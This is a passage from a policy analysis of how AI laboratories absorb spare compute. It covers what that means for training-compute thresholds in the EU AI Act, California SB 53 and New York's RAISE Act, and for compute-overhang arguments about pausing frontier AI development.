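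Distillation also helps developers that trail the leaders, but more on some tasks than others. When DeepSeek used R1's answers to train a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the small model scored 92.8 percent on a math test, close to R1's 97.3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 49.1 percent against R1's 71.5. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make up for part of a tenfold gap in compute, but not all. It also reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

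Five leading laboratories are too few to separate the effect of compute from differences in staff, data, age and choice of products. A laboratory may also have a lot of compute because its models are good, as when revenue from Anthropic's successful models paid for more chips. The laboratories' ranking can change within weeks of a new release, while chips may take months to affect a model. A better test would compare the same laboratory with and without some of its chips.

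### A sudden restriction at OpenAI

OpenAI came close to running such a test by accident on August 7, 2026, when it restricted research on its Astra models after early signs that they might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning work it analyzed, the GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that the other models had roughly three times as many GPUs as Astra before the restriction, and that the total allocation fell by only about 2 percent.

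This is strong evidence that a laboratory can quickly find other research for chips that suddenly become free. But researchers were already using these chips for reinforcement learning, so the switch needed no new customer, building or network. An earlier restriction, on July 20, had a different effect. OpenAI had shut down the service that ran its training jobs and restored it with tighter security, and reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted to the new rules.

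OpenAI didn't report whether the replacement experiments led to anything useful. Researchers had presumably run their most promising experiments first, so the ones they turned to after the restriction were probably worth less.

### When AI systems do the research

Inference is becoming part of research. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimated that this spending was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

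A day of agent work isn't necessarily worth a day of human work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required somebody to step in at least once. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown.

Using AI agents for research makes it harder to separate R&D compute from compute for customers. A chip can switch from answering a customer's question to writing code for a researcher without loading a different model, so much shorter gaps in customer demand become useful. Chips whose links are too slow for a large training run can also contribute to research by running agents. When an AI startup pays for a coding agent, the provider counts the work as serving a customer, even though it may help build a new model. Some of the agents' work also frees up compute. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with several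 improvements that let the company get more inference from the same hardware.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models inference compute as a supply of research labor. In the model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work each chip can produce. Humans have to do the remaining tasks, which eventually limit the pace of research.

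Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in this model, and a laboratory's inference chips supply three times as much labor as its human researchers. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how the tasks combine, the laboratory does about 3.2 times as much research as its staff could do alone. Doubling the inference chips raises this to 3.8 times, a gain of 22 percent. An unlimited number of chips would raise it only to 5.9 times.

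Better AI can do a larger share of tasks and gets more work from each chip. Tadepalli asks whether this could keep progress accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Both capability and efficiency would have to improve fast enough, which happened in 49 percent of simulations. Efficiency was usually the weaker of the two. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent figure as a probability, because the data are poor. Adding chips speeds up research in this model, but it doesn't change whether the acceleration can sustain itself.

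Cunningham and colleagues used a different method and reached a more skeptical result. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimated the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9 percent, though it seemed to be rising.

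Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that experiments need. If agents propose ten times as many experiments and a laboratory can run only twice as many, most of the proposals have to wait. The laboratory may then gain more from using its next spare chips to test ideas than to run more agents.

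## What the evidence means for training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States use the number of FLOP spent training a model to decide whether its developer has special duties. Spare compute adds to that number when it goes into a larger final training run, but most other ways of using it to make AI more capable leave the number unchanged.

### The thresholds in late 2026

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed other parts of the Act in July, did not change the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

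The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, set a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* added the same definition to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed that amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

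| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Main duties above it | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The same report, incidents within 72 hours |
| Further duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | None | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
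| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation, only for developers above the revenue line | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, with the same limit |

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the EU duties. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. The Commission applies these lighter duties to models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train.

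The EU's duties for AI model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not evaluate models, restrict access to them or fine their providers until August 2, 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

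### What one percent of the world's chips could train

About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. One percent of them, or 160,000, would perform

160,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

at an MFU of 40 percent, or about 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. They would reach the EU threshold in about two days and the American one in about 18. At xAI's reported MFU of 11 percent, they would still reach 10^26 in 66 days.

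But no single owner has these chips free in one place. Some are in storage, and others are idle for an hour at a time in clusters that somebody has already claimed. A company with a hall of 10,000 well-connected H100s would need 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than nine months to reach 10^26.

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would have cost $16 million at March 2026 contract rents. Many companies could afford that, but they would also need data, experienced staff and a training method that works. If final runs take 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute spending, as at OpenAI and MiniMax, total R&D compute would cost $70 million to $170 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A company that copies published methods would pay less.

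The resulting model might also be worth very little. A training run of 10^25 FLOP is a fiftieth the size of Grok 4's, and the model would have to compete with free open-weight models. The owner of the hall could instead rent out the chips and collect the $16 million without taking that risk. Companies that already train frontier models are best placed to turn spare chips into another one, and most of them have crossed the thresholds before. Extra capacity is therefore more likely to lead to more models from known developers than to an unexpected model from an unknown one.

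### How the use of the compute changes the law's reach

Suppose a laboratory in California trained its last model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then doubles its compute. If it trains its next model with twice as much compute, the run will take 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and exceed the state's threshold. The laboratory could instead use the new chips for experiments. If it finds a method that needs half as much compute, it can train an equally good model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below the threshold.

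The laboratory could also let its existing model reason for longer before answering, which would give users better answers but leave training compute unchanged. Or it could serve more customers, which would spread the model more widely without improving it. A cloud company that uses spare chips to serve another developer's model has no duties under the New York law either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

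GPT-5 is a practical example of this problem. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which public estimates put at roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-5 could be above or below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If a laboratory released a similar model today that was trained with less compute than the threshold, California would not require a report on it, even if it was the laboratory's best model.

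Reinforcement learning is easier to cover because both state laws count it. As it takes up a larger share of training, more models will exceed the thresholds. The EU's definition is broader because a recital of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A model that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for data generation would therefore exceed the EU threshold.

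Laboratories increasingly use their own models for research, sometimes before releasing them. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that the AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as placed on the market, and so be covered, if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service for others. California requires larger developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. These rules can apply to a research agent if its training compute crossed the threshold, but the compute the agent uses afterward doesn't count toward that threshold.

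### How many models cross the lines

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 such models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass that threshold in the coming months.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run so far, which would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

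Epoch AI forecast that about ten notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026. The number of models above 10^25 FLOP has risen quickly, which is consistent with that forecast. But the forecast is hard to check because developers now rarely publish their training compute, and the reports that California and New York require don't have to include it. OpenAI's smaller training run for GPT-5 also shows that a forecast based on past growth can go wrong.

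The rising count has led some governments to ask for a higher threshold. France and Germany wanted one to reduce the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. In the spring of 2026 it listed the threshold as under review but had not committed to an update.

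Whether the threshold should go up depends on what it is for. A threshold meant to cover the few most advanced models has to rise with the largest runs, but one meant to cover any model that could help somebody build a biological weapon may have to fall. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability shrinks about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP takes only 10^25 about two years later, which a mid-sized company might be able to supply with its spare chips.

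### A cheap first filter

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the run begins, when nobody can yet test the model. The estimate requires little more than the number of chips, their speed, the MFU and the length of the run, which a well-run laboratory tracks anyway. A high threshold spares universities and small companies from having to prove that their models are harmless. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 quotes the argument that companies above 10^26 FLOP spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and can therefore afford the paperwork.

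The main objection to training-compute thresholds is that compute is a poor measure of danger. DeepSeek trained R1 with less than half the compute set by the EU threshold. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of their sample, larger than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

In the EU, a model above the compute threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can argue that it doesn't. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* describes this process. The Commission can also designate an efficient model that falls below the threshold. The American definitions allow neither exception. Changing California's threshold takes a new law, although the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, starting by January 1, 2027.

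A developer could also avoid the duties that apply above the threshold by stopping a training run just below it. The loss in performance would be small. According to Mertens and colleagues' equation, a model that would have scored 50 percent on their test with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would still score about 47.5 percent with 9 × 10^25. But the duties are mostly to publish documents and report accidents, which the leading laboratories already do to some extent, so few of them have much to gain from stopping early.

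Training-compute thresholds therefore work reasonably well for choosing which training runs to examine early. They are much less suitable for deciding which models are safe to ignore, and will become even less so as more spare compute goes to experiments and longer reasoning.

### Thresholds on a developer's spending

One alternative is to cover the developer instead of the model. New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An amendment replaced the spending test with a revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

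The evidence on how laboratories use compute favors a threshold based on R&D compute spending, because it would count experiments, synthetic data and abandoned models as well as final training runs. That spending would have risen when OpenAI trained GPT-5, even though the final run shrank. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have been far above a threshold of $1 billion a year, while MiniMax and Z.ai would have been below it.

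Those two Chinese companies also show a weakness in the idea. Because they can copy what others have already discovered, their R&D spending understates what their models can do. The original RAISE Act partly addressed this by covering models that cost more than $5 million to train by distillation from a frontier model, but the amended definition dropped this clause.

Revenue is easier to verify than R&D compute but less closely tied to the risk. It mostly reflects how much compute serves customers, so a revenue threshold can miss a laboratory that uses nearly all its chips for research. A startup like Reflection AI, whose lease from SpaceX costs $1.8 billion a year, could train a model above 10^26 FLOP with investors' money and avoid the rules for large developers in both states until its revenue passed $500 million.

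A cost test for each model has a different problem, which is that it is weakest when spare compute is plentiful and rents are low. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The bill valued the operations at the market price of cloud compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at an MFU of 40 percent, so it would have cost $163 million in March 2026 but only $118 million at the lower rents of October 2025. If a glut had pushed rents below $1.44 an hour, the run would have cost less than $100 million and the bill would not have covered it.

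### Thresholds on hardware

A government could instead base a company's duties on the number of chips it controls. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did this until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order required companies to report any well-connected cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

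A hardware threshold covers chips whether or not they are in use, and it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the work they do. This is useful because that work can change within weeks, as it did at Colossus 1, or within days, as it did after OpenAI's Astra restriction. If companies were always slow to use spare compute, a regulator could wait for them to announce a training run.

A rule covering anyone with 100,000 or more chips would include cloud companies that train no frontier models, and it might miss a laboratory that rents 30,000 chips from each of four providers. To catch that laboratory, the rule would have to count rented chips as the tenant's. Some proposed treaties would go further and limit the number of chips.

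Barnett compares two ways of restricting compute for research. A cap on operations might allow a researcher 10^21 FLOP a month, about what one H100 can do in that time at 40 percent model FLOP utilization. Regulators could enforce this cap through cloud providers or counters built into chips. A hardware cap might allow five H100s, and regulators could enforce it through a registry that tracks where chips are.

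Barnett checked which of the 36 innovations in the catalog would have been possible under such limits. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would have allowed about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett notes that researchers under a cap would also find ways to use less compute, although the catalog leaves out failed experiments. Thresholds at the scale of a frontier training run are therefore far too high to affect much of the research that makes later models more efficient.

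### Capability tests

Testing models for dangerous abilities avoids using compute as a proxy. It would cover efficient models like R1 and could exempt large but harmless ones. OpenAI took this approach with its Astra models, restricting them because of what they might be able to do rather than because of their training compute. The AI Act also allows this approach, because it defines systemic risk by capabilities and uses compute only to create a presumption of that risk.

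Tests must also account for spare compute, because extra attempts make a model more likely to succeed. A model that stays under a hacking test's limit with one attempt per problem could exceed it with ten. A regulator would need to specify how much inference compute the test allows, and raise the amount as compute gets cheaper.

Testing models also requires staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, there will be three to nine models above 10^25 FLOP for each of those 36 people by the end of 2028. A compute threshold can help the unit choose which models to test first, but somebody also has to watch for capable models below the threshold.

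SB 53 provides practical standards for comparing these options. It requires the Department of Technology to consider each year whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on the first two standards, but outsiders can rarely verify it. For example, the published ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training time allow a more than fourfold difference in FLOP. Auditors could at least check R&D spending, which includes spending on research compute whatever it is used for. Of the alternatives, R&D spending best fits the evidence on absorption, provided that capability tests cover companies that spend little because they follow others.

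### Reporting unused capacity

None of the three laws requires the owner of idle chips to report them. A government that knew about them could judge how many large training runs were possible in the coming months. The total number of idle chips would help less than knowing which ones are linked and when they are free. A tenant could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months if one company had 50,000 linked H100s free from March, but nobody could use one percent of a country's chips for a frontier run if they were idle in scattered clusters.

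A useful report would therefore distinguish chips in storage, chips ready for a new user, and chips that somebody has claimed but isn't using. It would also state how well the chips are connected and when they could be available. The law would have to specify a single measure of utilization. Limiting the reporting duty to clusters of several thousand chips would exempt most universities and small companies.

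Regulators could compare the reports with chipmakers' sales records, customers' bills and electricity use, and inspect a sample of sites. Electricity use is only a rough guide because a GPU with a model loaded still draws power while it waits for requests. Companies would want the reports kept confidential, since a competitor or a customer negotiating a price could profit from knowing how many chips were free. California already exempts developers' reports on internal risks from public disclosure, and a rule on unused capacity could exempt these reports too.

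Reporting might also encourage waste. If idle chips brought extra scrutiny from a regulator, companies would have a reason to keep them busy with pointless work, such as rerunning completed tests, as xAI teams reportedly did. Inspectors could discourage this by asking what a sample of jobs was for, but they would need to see more of a laboratory's research than any of the three laws now routinely requires.

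## What the evidence means for pauses and compute overhang

The three laws require developers to publish documents and report accidents, but they don't stop anyone from building a more capable model. Some people want governments to go further and pause frontier AI development. A common objection is that chips would pile up in the meantime, creating a compute overhang that developers would use to make up the lost progress as soon as the pause ended.

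### How the idea became an argument against pauses

The term "compute overhang" originally referred to hardware getting ahead of software, not to pauses. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) imagined that computing power keeps doubling while the software for human-like intelligence proves very hard to write. By the time somebody succeeds, cheap hardware is so plentiful that the new AI can be copied until AIs outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes the alternative, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AIs remain rare for a while.

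In this original version, the overhang comes from a breakthrough in software. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, illustrates how much software can matter. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a benchmark problem in production planning. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

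Some readers of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* doubted that a large stock of hardware would still be unused. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of one chapter, a participant argued that if hardware is cheap and helpful, a project approaching human-level AI will already be using a lot of it. That is roughly what happened. Laboratories now spend billions of dollars a year on chips, so there is no huge stock of idle hardware for a new program to use.

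In OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman cited compute overhang as a reason to reach human-level AI soon, before the world had built many more chips. Readers discussing *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* raised two objections. They argued that developers could still increase their compute considerably within a few years, so an early arrival might leave more room for a sudden jump. They also noted that Altman later raised money to make more AI chips, which is odd for someone worried about an overhang. Altman's essay does leave room for slowing down, suggesting that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of training compute.

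Belrose's 2023 essay applied the argument to a pause that covers AI software but not chip design. If computing per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times as high after ten years, and developers could train much larger models the day the pause ended. Belrose counted only the improvement in chips. The world's stock of AI compute recently tripled in a year, and at that rate it would grow 16-fold in about two and a half years.

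People draw three different conclusions from this argument:

- A one-year pause delays dangerous AI by less than a year, so it helps less than its supporters hope.
- Progress is steeper after the pause than before it, so society has less time to get used to each new level of capability.
- The steep progress is so dangerous that the pause does more harm than good.

The only reason to reject a pause outright is that it would do net harm. Evidence that developers can catch up shows that a pause gains less time than it seems to, but it could still be worthwhile.

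### What has to happen for developers to catch up

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) finds that limits on training compute lead to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if developers can then return to roughly where they would have been without it. Chips also have to keep accumulating in the meantime.

A limit can end suddenly if it expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country makes a frightening advance. But a limit that stays in force and can't be evaded creates no burst of progress, however many chips exist. AI Impacts therefore suggests that a ceiling on training compute should rise gradually rather than disappear all at once.

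Whether developers can catch up after a pause is harder to predict. In one simple model, available compute determines capability, so a paused laboratory jumps back to the curve when the pause ends. In another, progress resumes at its old speed, so a one-year pause leaves the laboratory permanently a year behind. AI Impacts places the truth between the two and proposes imagining how much worse GPT-4 would have been if somebody had done a training run of the same size in 2018. The worse that model would have been, the less a laboratory can achieve with a sudden supply of chips.

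Laboratories learn from each training run how to do the next one. A run of 10^28 FLOP, about 20 times the largest known run, would go better if the laboratory had first done one of 10^27. Released models also bring in revenue, attract researchers, help with research and generate useful data. A paused laboratory loses some of these benefits, so it is less likely to catch up fully.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 supports this view, because extra compute didn't replace the experiments and data that a larger run would have needed. A laboratory coming out of a pause would have extra chips but would still have to run the experiments it had missed. The extra chips would let it run many of them at once, but not those that depend on earlier results.

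### A one-year pause, worked through

Suppose a laboratory's compute triples every year, productivity and the share of compute devoted to research stay constant, and the research elasticity ε is 1/2. Research speed is then proportional to the square root of compute, so it grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, each year.

Now suppose research stops completely for one year while chips keep accumulating. Without the pause, the laboratory would have made this much progress during the year:

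(√3 − 1) / γ ≈ 1.33, where γ = ½ ln 3 ≈ 0.549

The unit is the progress it would make in a year at its starting speed. When research resumes, its speed is √3 and still growing, so the time T needed to make up the missed progress satisfies

√3 × (e^(γT) − 1) / γ = (√3 − 1) / γ

which gives T = ln(2 − 1/√3) / γ ≈ 0.64 years. A milestone that the laboratory would have reached at the end of the year therefore arrives about 0.64 years, or nearly eight months, late.

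Research is 73 percent faster after the pause than just before it, but no faster than it would have been by then without a pause, because the laboratory has the same number of chips either way. If better models make research more productive, research is slower than it would have been, because the laboratory restarts with year-old models.

The result depends on what happens to the chips. The table assumes that research used half of the laboratory's compute before the pause and that compute triples every year after it.

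| Compute during the pause | Share for research afterward | Research speed at restart (before the pause = 1) | Delay of the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 50% | 1.73 | 0.64 years |
| Triples | 75% | 2.12 | 0.54 years |
| Triples | 100% | 2.45 | 0.48 years |
| Grows by half | 50% | 1.22 | 0.85 years |
| Doesn't grow | 50% | 1.00 | 1 year |

A laboratory that moves chips from serving customers to research after a pause makes faster progress than it would have made on the same date without the pause. If it kept 75 percent of its compute in research, then about 1.9 years after restarting it would move ahead of where it would have been without the pause. However, it could have moved those chips without pausing, so the pause causes the extra speed only if it gives the laboratory a reason to move them, such as fear of having fallen behind.

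Even if the laboratory puts every chip into research, it is still delayed by almost six months. The delay is longer if it buys chips more slowly, and if its stock doesn't grow at all, it resumes its old path a year late. The elasticity, ε, matters less. If the chip stock triples and the research share stays the same, the delay is 0.73 years when ε is 0.33 and 0.57 years when ε is 0.67.

The delay is shorter for more distant milestones. A milestone due two years after the pause began arrives 0.40 years late, and one due three years after it began arrives 0.24 years late, because a year of early, slow research makes up a smaller share of the fast-growing total as time passes.

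In this example, a pause is more valuable shortly before AI becomes dangerous than earlier. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at the milestone that was due after one year. The pause gives people 12 extra months to prepare with older models, but the laboratory then reaches the danger point in 0.64 years instead of a full year, so people lose about four months of preparation with newer models. The pause does net harm only if a month of preparation with newer models is worth almost three times as much as a month with older ones. If the danger point was due after three years, people lose about nine months with newer models, and the pause does net harm if a month with them is worth only about a third more.

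People disagree about how useful the older models would be. Belrose expected safety research to stagnate during a pause, in which case the 12 months would be worth little. AI Impacts also considers time more valuable shortly before dangerous models arrive, when researchers have stronger models to study and know better what the dangerous ones will look like.

### Replies to the overhang argument

If overhangs were common, other technologies should have had them. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies. It looked for cases where something external stopped progress, an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly.

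The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, during which engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record then rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to its old trend before another pause. Optical fiber did return to its trend after a pause, but that pause happened because the next generation of cables needed three technical improvements at once. In a discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, readers considered the growth of the US Navy between the world wars as another partial example, though a navy's size depends heavily on international politics.

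AI Impacts suggests several reasons overhangs are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a field during a ban, and suppliers have less reason to improve an input when one of its main buyers stops using it.

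This search is better evidence about how often the conditions for an overhang occur together than about what happens when they do. Few of the technologies faced an external ban that later ended completely, and few inputs grow as fast as AI compute. If an input improves by 5 percent a year, a one-year ban leaves a backlog too small to notice on a graph, whereas the number of AI chips could triple in that time. A reader of AI Impacts argued that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute that gets cheaper regardless of a pause.

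Another reply is that a pause would reduce the supply of everything AI research needs. If laboratories can't train new models, they have less reason to order chips, chipmakers have less reason to expand, and fewer students enter the field. Several shortages would hold back progress after the pause, and even plentiful chips would remove only one of them.

How much chip purchases would fall depends on the length of the pause. The five leading developers' research uses roughly 19 percent of the world's running AI compute, so about four fifths of current demand could continue even if that research stopped. Customers have already reserved most of Amazon's cloud capacity for 2027, and Anthropic's purchase commitments last for years. A one-year pause might therefore have little effect on the number of chips. A ten-year pause would probably have a large effect, since investors are paying for chips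 partly because they expect future models to be more useful than today's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI with current methods would be catastrophic, reject the overhang argument for a different reason. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that keeping all the chips busy wouldn't make progress gradual. An AI that needs a large share of the world's compute might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand smarter AIs to run.

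They also note that the chips used to train a model become available to run it once training ends. Suppose a laboratory trained a model on 100,000 H100s, and the model needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At 20 percent of their peak speed, these chips can produce 100 million tokens a second, enough for two million copies each generating 50 tokens a second. This spare capacity appears after any large training run, with or without a pause.

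Their objection weakens Altman's case for moving quickly, but it doesn't show that a pause would leave no overhang. If an AI crosses such a threshold after a pause, it may have even more chips to run on than it would have had before. The value of the pause then depends on whether people used the time to make AI safer. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat Altman's later drive for more chips as proof that his worry about overhang was an excuse. They may be right about his motives, but the argument about overhang could still be sound.

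### Why busy chips can be part of an overhang

During a pause in research, laboratories could use their chips to serve customers, and many have customers waiting. Even if every chip were busy when the pause ended, they could still have a large reserve, because they could move chips from customers back to research.

The reserve that matters for a pause is all the compute a developer could move to research within a given time, whether it is idle or in use now. A laboratory with 50,000 well-connected chips, all serving customers, has a larger reserve than one with 5,000 idle chips scattered across several sites. Idle chips that can't run the developer's software, like many of those in China's data centers, add little to this reserve.

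Laboratories can reassign compute quickly. DeepSeek moved serving machines to research every night, and OpenAI found other research for most of its restricted Astra chips within a week. If a laboratory that normally splits its compute evenly between research and other uses moved every chip to research, its R&D compute would double, and research would speed up by 41 percent if ε = 1/2.

Few laboratories would go that far. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned at least $5 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers, so moving those chips would be very expensive. Customers with long contracts might also be entitled to the chips. Suppose a laboratory's compute triples during a one-year pause, but new contracts tie up half of the chips that would normally return to research. Research then restarts with 1.5 times its old compute, and the delay in the worked example rises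 from 0.64 to 0.85 years.

The chips companies buy during a pause may also be less suitable for research. A company that expects only to serve customers has little reason to pay for the fast links between chips that a large training run needs. After a long pause, much of the new compute might be poorly suited to training the largest models, which a count of H100-equivalents wouldn't show.

Other companies use most of the world's chips, and a laboratory would have to rent or buy them before using them for research. The lease of Colossus 1 shows that this can take only weeks when the owner wants to rent out a whole site. Getting chips from thousands of satisfied tenants would probably take much longer and raise rents.

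### How compute growth affects an agreement between countries

Accumulating chips can also cause problems before a pause ends. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement in which two countries, a leader in AI and a follower six months behind, both stop capability research. If either country secretly resumes research, the other has to find out and respond before the cheating country gains a decisive advantage.

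At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, even though it is only six months behind. In the model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. But compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret program that starts later has more chips, so it catches up sooner:

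| Time since the pause began | Time the follower would need to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months |

The capability gap stays the same throughout, so someone comparing only the two countries' best models wouldn't notice that the leader had less time to respond.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. In the main example, each country values the agreement at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country caught in time ends up in the open race. Cheating stops paying when the chance of getting caught in time reaches

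(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 percent

As the time available for detection shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of detection. The required rate of detection rises from 0.032 per month at the start to 0.067 after two years. Above a rate of 0.056, monitoring costs so much that each country would do better in the open race, so in the model the agreement can last only until month 18.9.

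If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement could last only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost would prevent it from starting. The agreement could also last until month 25.5 if both countries committed to the same safety research, since this would make cooperation more valuable. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would need 4.4 months to catch up, which is too little time for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

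The exact dates mean little because Gan chose the countries' values and the cost of monitoring for illustration. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting on schedule. Cheating is therefore a serious threat only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The model also assumes that countries keep adding chips at the same rate, regardless of how the agreement affects demand.

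The benefits of a pause depend just as much on assumptions. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month mutual pause with continued safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 7 percent if the first country to reach the final milestone can end the danger from the other country's AI. If it can't, the pause cuts the risk only from 99 to 79 percent.

### Limits on training and limits on chips

The narrowest kind of pause would ban training runs above a certain size. Most R&D compute goes to other work, so laboratories could continue most of their experiments. Suppose the supply of chips tripled during a one-year ban and better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third. The first large run after the ban could then use nine times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Because smaller models would keep improving during the ban, it would slow progress less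 than a full pause, but it would still allow a sudden jump at the end.

Banning all capability research would stop methods from accumulating, but chips could still accumulate. Suppose a laboratory has 100 chips, uses half of them for research, and would normally triple its stock in a year. The table shows what happens by the end of a one-year pause.

| Policy | Chips serving customers | Chips that could return to research at the old 50% share |
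|---|---|---|
| No pause | 150 | 150 already in research |
| Research stops, purchases continue | 300 | 150 |
| Research stops, stock frozen | 100 | 50 |

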